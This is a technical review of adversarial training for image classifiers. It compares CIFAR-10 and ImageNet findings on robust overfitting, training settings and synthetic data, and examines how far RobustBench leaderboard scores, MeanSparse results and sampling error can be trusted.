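Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for more epochs hurts accuracy on new images in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end. Over the same period, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and clean test accuracy rose by half a point.

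Robust overfitting reduces a network's robustness on held-out images. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it leaves the network robust on its training images, so the trainer needs to test on held-out images to detect it.

The remedy was early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen with 1,000 such images reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their peak robust accuracy was lower. Stronger weight decay, MixUp and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) did no better than early stopping.

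On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a released ResNet-50 that was robust at 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs. This drop is nearly three times as large as the one on CIFAR-10 but is weaker evidence of overfitting. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of nine points across epochs, and clean accuracy fell from 63.0% to 49.5%. Clean accuracy did not fall on CIFAR-10, so part of the ImageNet drop may come from unstable training.

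Longer training can still improve robustness on ImageNet. When Singh and colleagues extended training from 50 to 300 epochs, robust accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.7 points on all six of their small networks. They kept the checkpoint that scored best on held-out images, so these figures would not show a decline near the end of a run.

According to Singh and colleagues, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo et al., 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that longer training did not improve robustness, but its experiments used only CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The number of different images probably explains the disagreement better than how often each one is repeated. A 300-epoch run on ImageNet uses each image 300 times, more often than Rice and colleagues used each CIFAR image. But ImageNet has 25 times as many images to memorise, and heavy augmentation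 alters them every time.

Mo and colleagues did agree with Singh and colleagues that ImageNet-21k weights are no better a starting point than ImageNet-1K weights.

### Weight decay, batch size and optimiser

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) compared the code behind about 20 published methods and found that basic settings differed widely. Weight decay, for example, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The paper then varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-10.

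Weight decay had the largest effect. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet, increasing it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and then to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 48.7% and then to 52.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. With the smaller values, the network learned faster but overfitted more. This gain of almost six points is larger than those claimed for many new training methods, so some of their gains may have come from training settings rather than the methods themselves.

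Weight decay can matter as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR, but the best value depends on the rest of the recipe. A value of 0.5 helped Debenedetti and colleagues, who used light augmentation. The same value badly hurt the networks that Singh and colleagues trained with heavy augmentation, though they saw almost no difference between 0.005 and 0.05. Values from the two datasets are also hard to compare, because most CIFAR recipes use SGD and most recent ImageNet recipes use AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient and with a much smaller learning rate.

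On CIFAR, batch size mattered little once the learning rate was scaled with it. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch from 128 to 512 images without changing the learning rate, the Wide ResNet's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%. There is little evidence on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille gained about one point by using smaller batches for a ResNet-152, and the main recipes since then have used batches of 512 to 4,096 images.

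Two smaller findings from CIFAR carry over less clearly:

- Label smoothing added up to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and at most half a point on ImageNet.
- Gradually raising the learning rate or the radius at the start changed a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by less than half a point. ImageNet transformers are more fragile early in training, and a longer warm-up may be what kept DeiT-S from collapsing.

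The choice of optimiser depends on the network more than on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 48.5% with SGD and 42.4% with AdamW. Bai and colleagues likewise found that AdamW made adversarial training of a ResNet-50 collapse on ImageNet. Transformers and ConvNeXt, however, normally train with AdamW.

### Weight averaging, activations and network size

Gowal and colleagues started from a 28-layer Wide ResNet with 50.8% robust accuracy and tested possible improvements separately. A running average of the weights added 1.4 points. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

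The benefit of weight averaging nearly disappeared in the ImageNet runs of Singh et al. and Liu et al. One possible reason is that both teams lowered the learning rate smoothly towards zero. The weights then hardly change in the last epochs, so averaging them produces nearly the same network.

Gowal and colleagues gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 by replacing ReLU with SiLU, but other smooth functions did not help consistently, and they still considered ReLU a good choice. On ImageNet, SiLU helped a ResNet-50 much more in single-step than in multi-step training. The small CIFAR-10 gain fits that pattern, because Gowal and colleagues trained with ten attack steps.

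Larger networks were more robust on CIFAR-10, as they are on ImageNet. A 46-layer Wide ResNet also beat a wider 28-layer one by one point on CIFAR-10, with both taking about five hours to train. Peng and colleagues likewise found that deeper, narrower ResNets did better on ImageNet, up to the depth at which single-step training collapsed.

### Augmentation combined with weight averaging

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that augmentation beyond crops and flips improves robustness on CIFAR-10 when combined with weight averaging. Earlier studies by Rice et al. and Gowal et al. had concluded that such augmentation did not help. The table gives the robust accuracy of a 28-layer Wide ResNet.

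| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix alone lowered robust accuracy by about a point, but CutMix with weight averaging raised it by three. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging weights works like combining the predictions of several networks, which helps most when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse when training uses random crops, whereas with CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training while individual predictions keep changing. On 10,000 images, three snapshots from one run each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

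CutMix added 1.8 points to a ResNet-18 and 3.6 to a much larger Wide ResNet, which fits the idea that augmentation needs spare capacity. It also raised the result on Tiny ImageNet from 21.8% to 23.8%.

On full ImageNet, heavy augmentation helps larger networks even without weight averaging. MixUp added 5.2 points to Liu and colleagues' Swin-S before any weight averaging. This also conflicts with the CIFAR ranking, in which MixUp added only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that blending two images, as MixUp does, destroys fine detail, whereas pasting a rectangle from one image into another, as CutMix does, preserves it within each part. The better choice for a large ImageNet network is still unclear, because Liu and colleagues did not test CutMix, and Debenedetti and colleagues found MixUp better than CutMix in tests with a tiny network and 100 classes.

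### TRADES

TRADES, introduced in 2019, is the best-known alternative to the ordinary adversarial loss. It separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second is the most an attack can change the network's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Only the first term uses the correct label. A higher β gives more weight to stability and usually lowers clean accuracy.

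Even on CIFAR-10, researchers disagree about how much TRADES improves on ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 56.6% published for TRADES. But Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, a difference that can matter more than the choice of loss.

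Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training, using the same settings and early stopping for both. TRADES had 51.9% robust accuracy and ordinary adversarial training had 50.8%, but TRADES had about two points lower clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training at a slightly larger radius, 9.6/255, reached 51.8% robust accuracy.

Singh and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy loss throughout, so their ImageNet experiments do not test TRADES. The closest evidence comes from logit pairing, a similar penalty that added about two points in Xie and Yuille's experiments. A one-point gain from TRADES on ImageNet is plausible, but it would matter less than the choice of network or augmentation.

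### Synthetic images and scaling laws

Extra data brought the largest improvements on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues first used real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by an ordinary classifier. In their standard setup, adding 500,000 photographs instead of 200,000 raised robust accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1%, but adding a million did no better, probably because the additional photographs were less like those in CIFAR-10.

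Diffusion models removed this limit because they can generate as many CIFAR-like images as needed. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer kind, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). Its sampling method produced more realistic images in the same time, and training on them raised both clean and robust accuracy.

RobustBench lists the resulting 70-layer Wide ResNet, trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 70.7% robust accuracy. A network of the same design from 2021 reached 66.1% with 100 million images from an older generator. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.1% without any added images.

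Synthetic images also help on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues added 4 million, or about three for every real image. On CIFAR-10, 50 million synthetic images amount to a thousand for every real one. Matching that ratio on ImageNet would take about 1.3 billion images, roughly the number of web images that AdvXL used.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws on CIFAR-10 that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data. The laws indicated that earlier record-setting networks used compute inefficiently. By choosing a better balance of network size and data, the team beat the previous record with 20% less training compute and 70% less compute per prediction. Their largest network, a 94-layer Wide ResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 73.7% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

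The laws also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. People shown the attacked images also scored only about 90%, because some perturbations had changed the images so much that the original label no longer fit. This limit can't be applied to ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes and is usually attacked with a smaller perturbation radius.

### Wide ResNets and transformers

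Wide ResNets hold nearly all the top places on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The best transformer there, XCiT-L12, reaches 57.6% robust accuracy, despite pretraining on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Swin-L and then the much larger ViTs of AdvXL set the records.

The most likely reason is a lack of data, since transformers need more than convolutional networks do and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The small images are also an obstacle, because the usual 16-pixel patches would divide each one into just four tokens.

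The ImageNet results do not clearly show that convolutional networks are worse than transformers. ConvNeXt-L came within about a point of Swin-L. The Wide ResNets tested on ImageNet had an older design and shorter training, which probably explains much of their deficit.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues tested the data explanation on CIFAR-10. They trained ViTs with 2-pixel patches, which give 256 tokens per image, on the 50 million EDM images and the real ones. They used TRADES with ten attack steps and replaced SGD with Lion, a newer optimiser.

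Training ViT-B on 90% generated images instead of only real ones raised its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and its accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%. Generated images alone did almost as well as the 90% mix.

The next table compares the ViTs with two Wide ResNets. Each epoch is probably 50,000 images, since full passes through 50 million images would be impractical at the reported training speed.

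| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 94 layers (Bartoldson) | 300 million | – | 93.7% | 73.7% |

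Wu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3.9 points over the previous best, but they compare ViT-L with an earlier record of 71.1%. ViT-L beats the network of Bartoldson and colleagues by 1.3 points. After the same number of epochs, ViT-B beats the 70-layer Wide ResNet by only 0.6 points, though ViT-B has a third of the parameters and needs 44% less computation per image. Wu and colleagues did not train a Wide ResNet for 10,000 epochs, so some of ViT-L's lead may come from its longer training.

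The optimiser does not explain the result. Lion raised a smaller Wide ResNet's score by only 0.1 points, while ViT-B trained badly with SGD, reaching just 75.1% on clean images. The longer ViT-B run also limits how far Mo and colleagues' finding applies to CIFAR-10, because tripling the epochs added 1.2 points once the network had enough different images.

### Verdicts

| Finding on CIFAR-10 | Evidence on ImageNet | Verdict |
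|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy peaks and then falls by 8 points | One ResNet-50 fell by 23 points, but long runs of newer networks still gained | Confirmed for one network, and avoidable |
| Longer training does not help transformers | 300 epochs beat 50 by 4 to 5 points for ViT-S | Reversed |
| Small changes in weight decay matter, by up to 6 points | No effect between 0.005 and 0.05, large effects at 0.5 | Partly confirmed, with a different best value |
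| Larger batches need a higher learning rate | One comparison, slightly in favour of smaller batches | Barely tested |
| Label smoothing adds up to 0.8 points | Changes of 0 to 0.5 points | Little effect |
| SGD beats AdamW by 6 points | Also true for ResNet-50, but transformers use AdamW | Depends on the network |
| Weight averaging adds 1.4 points | 0.2 points or less | Not confirmed |
| SiLU adds 0.8 points | About 9 points with one attack step, under 3 with several | Confirmed, and larger with weak attacks |
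| Larger networks are more robust | Robust accuracy rises up to a billion parameters | Confirmed |
| CutMix helps only with weight averaging | Heavy augmentation helps large networks without averaging | Partly confirmed |
| TRADES adds about 1 point | No matched comparison in the main recipes | Open |
| Synthetic images add about 10 points | 3 to 5 points from far fewer images per real one | Confirmed |
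| Scaling laws predict a limit near 90% | Too few runs to fit similar laws | Untested |
| Wide ResNets beat transformers | Swin and ViT lead, with ConvNeXt close behind Swin | Reversed, and since 2025 on CIFAR-10 too |

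## Robust accuracy records and how far the numbers can be trusted

Between 2020 and 2025, the highest robust accuracy reported on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from about 38% to 71.5%. The top entry on the public leaderboard, RobustBench, was much lower in July 2026, at 62.1%, and a better-adapted attack has probably reduced that to 58.9%. Many of the gaps between top networks are a point or less, and a different sample of test images or a different image size can change a score by more than that.

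### The rules for entry

An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack doesn't suit it. RobustBench therefore excludes the kinds of network on which standard attacks are least reliable. Croce and colleagues accept a network only if it meets three conditions:

- **Useful gradients.** The gradient with respect to the pixels must generally not be zero. A network that rounds its input to a few levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output.
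- **No randomness.** The network must always give the same answer for the same image. Random steps make gradients noisy, and they also blur the definition of robust accuracy, since the network may classify an image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.
- **No search at test time.** The network must not solve an optimisation problem for each image it classifies. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or expensive.

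Defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences.

The maintainers run AutoAttack on each entry themselves. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use 5,000 validation images and a radius of 4/255.

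The resulting score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard was proved robust on 32.2% of images and withstood AutoAttack on 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.7% of clean images correctly. Exact methods do not scale to large networks, and provable bounds are often far too low for networks that were not trained for provable robustness.

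### Two scores for each network

RobustBench gives two robust accuracies per network. One is the score under AutoAttack. The other, called the best known robust accuracy, is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other test that the maintainers or outside researchers have run.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two are nearly the same. For example, adding the MultiTargeted attack lowers scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by at most 0.13 points.

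Networks with unusual components can lose much more accuracy. One CIFAR-10 entry uses an activation that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack, but restarting the black-box Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.4%. Another entry was built by adding a block that solves a differential equation to an existing network. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 71.3% under AutoAttack and 64.2% when the attacker also uses perturbations computed on the original network. The original network scores 66.6%, so the block added only apparent robustness.

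AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks unreliable, for instance because a black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attacks failed. The leaderboard shows this warning for both networks.

### The records at 4/255

The table lists the highest AutoAttack results over time and the leaderboard's current top entry. It leaves out EfficientNet-L1, whose 58.6% robust accuracy in 2020 was measured with a PGD attack.

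| Date | Network | Parameters | Robust | On RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 69 million | 38.1% | Yes |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti) | 104 million | 47.6% | Yes |
| 2022 | ViT-B/16 (Rebuffi) | 86 million | 53.5% | No |
| 2023 | Swin-L (Liu) | 197 million | 59.6% | Yes |
| January 2024 | ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 1,013 million | 71.0% | No |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197 million | 62.1%, probably 58.9% after a retest | Yes |
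| 2025 | Largest network of Wu, Huang and colleagues | – | 71.5% | No |

Record scores have been absent from the leaderboard before. When Peng and colleagues claimed its top position in 2023, Rebuffi and colleagues had already reported a higher score.

The RobustBench leaderboard is not a complete list of published results. AdvXL is absent from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks of February 2025, as listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The entry rules do not explain its absence, because AdvXL is a plain vision transformer with no random steps and anyone can download its weights. Bunzel, who compiled the July 2026 snapshot, notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

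Wang's team measured AdvXL's 71.0% robust accuracy themselves, so it lacks the independent run that leaderboard entries get. The figure is still credible because AutoAttack has rarely been far off for plain adversarially trained networks, and a nine-point lead over the top leaderboard entry is too large to be sampling error.

RobustBench classifies 29 of its 30 ImageNet networks as using no additional training data. For a team that can train only on ImageNet, Swin-L would therefore be a more useful comparison than the web-trained AdvXL.

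### MeanSparse

The leaderboard's top entry is not a newly trained network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed a filter that anyone can add to a network after adversarial training, without changing its weights. It sits in front of each activation function and treats every channel separately:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

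Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and α sets the width of the band of values that the filter replaces with the mean. If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2, every value between 0 and 0.4 becomes 0.2, while a value of 0.5 is unchanged.

The reasoning is that values close to the mean are very common and so carry little information about the image, but an attacker can still exploit small changes to them. On CIFAR-10, values of α below 0.25 hardly affected clean accuracy. Setting up the filter takes one pass through the training images to compute the mean and standard deviation, which took 102 seconds for a large Wide ResNet.

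Inside the flattened band, the output does not depend on the input, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues point out that this would interfere with training, so they add the filter afterwards. The zero gradient also interferes with gradient attacks. Values outside the band pass through unchanged, so the network as a whole still has non-zero gradients and satisfies RobustBench's rules.

Athalye and colleagues developed a way around such layers in 2018. The attacker runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the layer. RobustBench reports results with this method for three MeanSparse networks, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. The table also includes two ImageNet networks, whose values in the last column are less certain.

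| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned Wide ResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.6% | 62.1% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 59.6% | 58.2% |

On all three CIFAR networks, the adapted attack removes the gain and leaves the network slightly less robust than it was without the filter. The leaderboard shows no AutoAttack warning for any of the three.

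The evidence for a retest on ImageNet is indirect. Bunzel lists Swin-L with MeanSparse at 62.12%, but *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AdvXL's) lists the same network at 58.92%. Both took their figures from RobustBench. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figure for MeanSparse comes from the AutoAttack column, so the ImageNet figure probably does too. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* identifies networks by their names in RobustBench's model collection, whose CIFAR-10 table gives the best known scores, so its lower figure is probably the best known score on ImageNet.

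Their list has at least one other discrepancy, giving the ConvNeXt-B of Liu and colleagues as 54.5% instead of 55.8%. But the two ImageNet drops are similar to those on CIFAR, and MeanSparse hides gradients in the same way on any dataset. Until someone shows otherwise, the unmodified Swin-L is the safer choice.

### Sampling error

A score from 5,000 images is an estimate of the score on all possible test images. For a true robust accuracy *p* and *n* randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is approximately

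$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When robust accuracy is near 60%, the 95% margin of sampling error is 1.4 percentage points either way for RobustBench's 5,000 images, 3.0 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.4 for the full validation set of 50,000.

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained score higher on the group's own sample of 1,000 images than on the leaderboard's 5,000. Reznik and colleagues confirmed Swin-L's score on the smaller sample and tested 17 other leaderboard networks on it. The table shows some of their results.

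| Network | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 38.1% | 40.0% | +1.9 |
| XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti) | 47.6% | 49.6% | +2.0 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem (Singh) | 54.7% | 56.0% | +1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem (Singh) | 57.7% | 60.5% | +2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 58.5% | 60.1% | +1.6 |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 59.6% | 62.3% | +2.7 |

Every network scores higher on the smaller sample because all of them are tested on the same, slightly easier images, though the differences are within the three-point margin. The choice of sample alone can therefore produce a two-point lead.

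The models' order can also change with the test images. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L beats Singh and colleagues' by 0.8 points on the leaderboard's images but loses by 0.4 points, or four images, on the set of 1,000.

Comparisons of two networks on the same images are more precise than the intervals above suggest, because both networks succeed or both fail on many images, and those images don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one network succeeds on *d* of the images, chance alone produces a lead of up to about 1.96√*d* images in 95% of cases.

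Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by about 20 images out of 5,000. That lead would be statistically significant only if their results differed on roughly 100 images or fewer (2% of the set), which is unlikely for such different designs. The first version of MeanSparse claimed an ImageNet record with 59.64%, compared with 59.56% for Swin-L, but that is a lead of four images, which is almost no evidence that it is more robust.

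Larger leads are unlikely to be due to chance. For example, the ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues beat the ViT-B of Rebuffi and colleagues by 2.8 points, or 140 of the 5,000 images. Chance would not explain this lead even if the two networks had disagreed on every image.

These calculations treat each network as fixed. Peng and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed changes robust accuracy by about 0.3 points (one standard deviation) in short runs. For most large ImageNet recipes, only one trained network is available, so we can't tell how much of a small lead comes from chance in training.

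### Larger test images

Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on images 224 pixels across had higher robust accuracy when tested on images of 256 or 288 pixels. One might expect lower accuracy, because a larger image gives an attacker more pixel values to change by 4/255 each. An image 288 pixels across has 65% more of these values than one of 224.

Even at 320 pixels, their ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points under attack and 1.2 on clean images, for about twice as much computation per image.

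A likely reason is that training enlarges random crops to the full input size, so objects appear larger in training than in testing. Larger test images correct this mismatch. The benefit would then have little to do with the attack, and the similar gain on clean images is consistent with this.

The 1.7-point gain is larger than many gains claimed for new training methods, and it nearly closes the gap between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. RobustBench includes ImageNet networks with different input sizes, so readers should check the sizes before comparing two recipes. AdvXL's last training stage used 336-pixel images, but the effect of input size is probably minor there. It would have to be almost seven times as large as in ConvNeXt-L to account for AdvXL's 11.4-point lead over Swin-L.

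### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy but often omit the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up the missing figure for nearly all RobustBench networks in published papers and a standard model library. The table gives the results for the 30 ImageNet networks, whose clean accuracy averages 73.1%.

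| Compared with | Clean accuracy of the comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture, ordinary training | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |
| The median network on a public ImageNet leaderboard | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| The best network on that leaderboard | 91.0% | −17.9 points |

The fairest way to measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy is to compare each network with a normally trained one of the same architecture. The median loss is 7.7 points, and individual networks range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. On CIFAR-10 the average loss is about the same, 7.6 points, although the perturbation radius there is twice as large.

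Clean accuracy has improved along with robustness. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2020 averaged 60.3% on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Part of this gain comes from better architectures, which would also have done better with ordinary training.

Bunzel's figures may understate how much ordinary accuracy older architectures lose through adversarial training. For networks in the model library, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes, but newer recipes give better results. The ordinary accuracies also come from different evaluations, not a new test on RobustBench's 5,000 images, so small differences for single networks are unreliable.

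Whether the cost is worth paying depends partly on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share *q* of all images, and an ordinary network gets every one of them wrong. The average robust network on the leaderboard gets 46.7% of them right but loses 8.5 points on the rest. The two make equally many errors when

$$8.5\,(1-q)=46.7\,q$$

which gives *q* ≈ 15%. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer errors in total. This calculation counts all errors equally. A filter for banned images might accept many ordinary mistakes to stop a few deliberate evasions.

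### Ranking networks without an attack

Every score so far depends on a particular attack, norm and radius. Wang and colleagues argue against equating robustness with accuracy under any one such test, since future attackers won't necessarily keep to its limits. AutoAttack is also slow. On one H100 processor, it took 5.4 hours to test Swin-L with MeanSparse on 1,000 images, so testing it on RobustBench's 5,000 images would take more than a day.

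Structural gradient alignment is a proposed measure of robustness that needs no attack. It is based on the idea that a robust network is most sensitive to pixels along the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of an object. For each image, the method computes the gradient of the loss for the class the network predicts. It keeps mainly the signs of the gradient, smooths the result and marks the strongest edges in it. It then marks the edges in the image in the same way and measures how well the two sets of edges coincide.

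Ten unlabelled photographs are enough to rank a group of networks by robustness. The whole procedure took about 18 seconds for 14 ImageNet networks. Without any information about the networks' robustness, it put 90% of all pairs in the same order as AutoAttack when it used photographs of faces and 89% when it used photographs of places, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Fourteen networks form 91 pairs, and the method gets about ten of them wrong. Many of the others are easy, because the scores range from 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 59%. The method is good enough for a first screening, which is the use Wang and colleagues recommend, but it can't determine which of two networks is more robust when their scores are a point apart.

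It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from matching structure. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient values, agreement with a ranking by PGD fell by only 7 to 11 points for these networks. Because the measure relies on gradients, a network that masks its gradients might distort it too.

Different l-infinity attacks rank models similarly. Fifty-step PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack at 4/255 put 88 of the 91 model pairs in the same order. One of the three exceptions involves the doubtful figure for ConvNeXt-B, and the two attacks agree on that pair if the correct score is 55.8%. Changing the norm affects the rankings more. Under l2 and l1 attacks, the ViT-B of Singh and colleagues overtook their ConvNeXt-B.

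### Images outside the radius

Robust accuracy measures performance only on images very close to a test photograph, and everyday disturbances such as fog can change an image far more. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10.

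Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust ImageNet networks put the boundaries between categories where people do, a question further from the threat model. They used ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from ARES-Bench. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two would confidently assign to different classes, such as a lion and a race car. A generative model produced the images, and an evolutionary search adjusted its inputs without using gradients, so gradient masking could not affect the search.

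This gave 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. On the images made to divide it from another network, each network agreed with people's choices about half the time:

| Network | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
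| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

The average of 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always give different answers and a person can agree with only one of them. But in a simulation, a network that classified the images as people do reached 85% to 88%, about as high as people's agreement with the majority of other viewers. None of the four networks came close to that, even on images that all ten people put in the same class. Swin-L did no better, although it is 20 points more robust than ResNet-101.

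Images designed to fool a network show its worst performance, so Reznik and colleagues also tested the 17 other leaderboard networks, which were not used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't be used to determine whether adversarial training moves networks' boundaries closer to human ones. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more closely with people.
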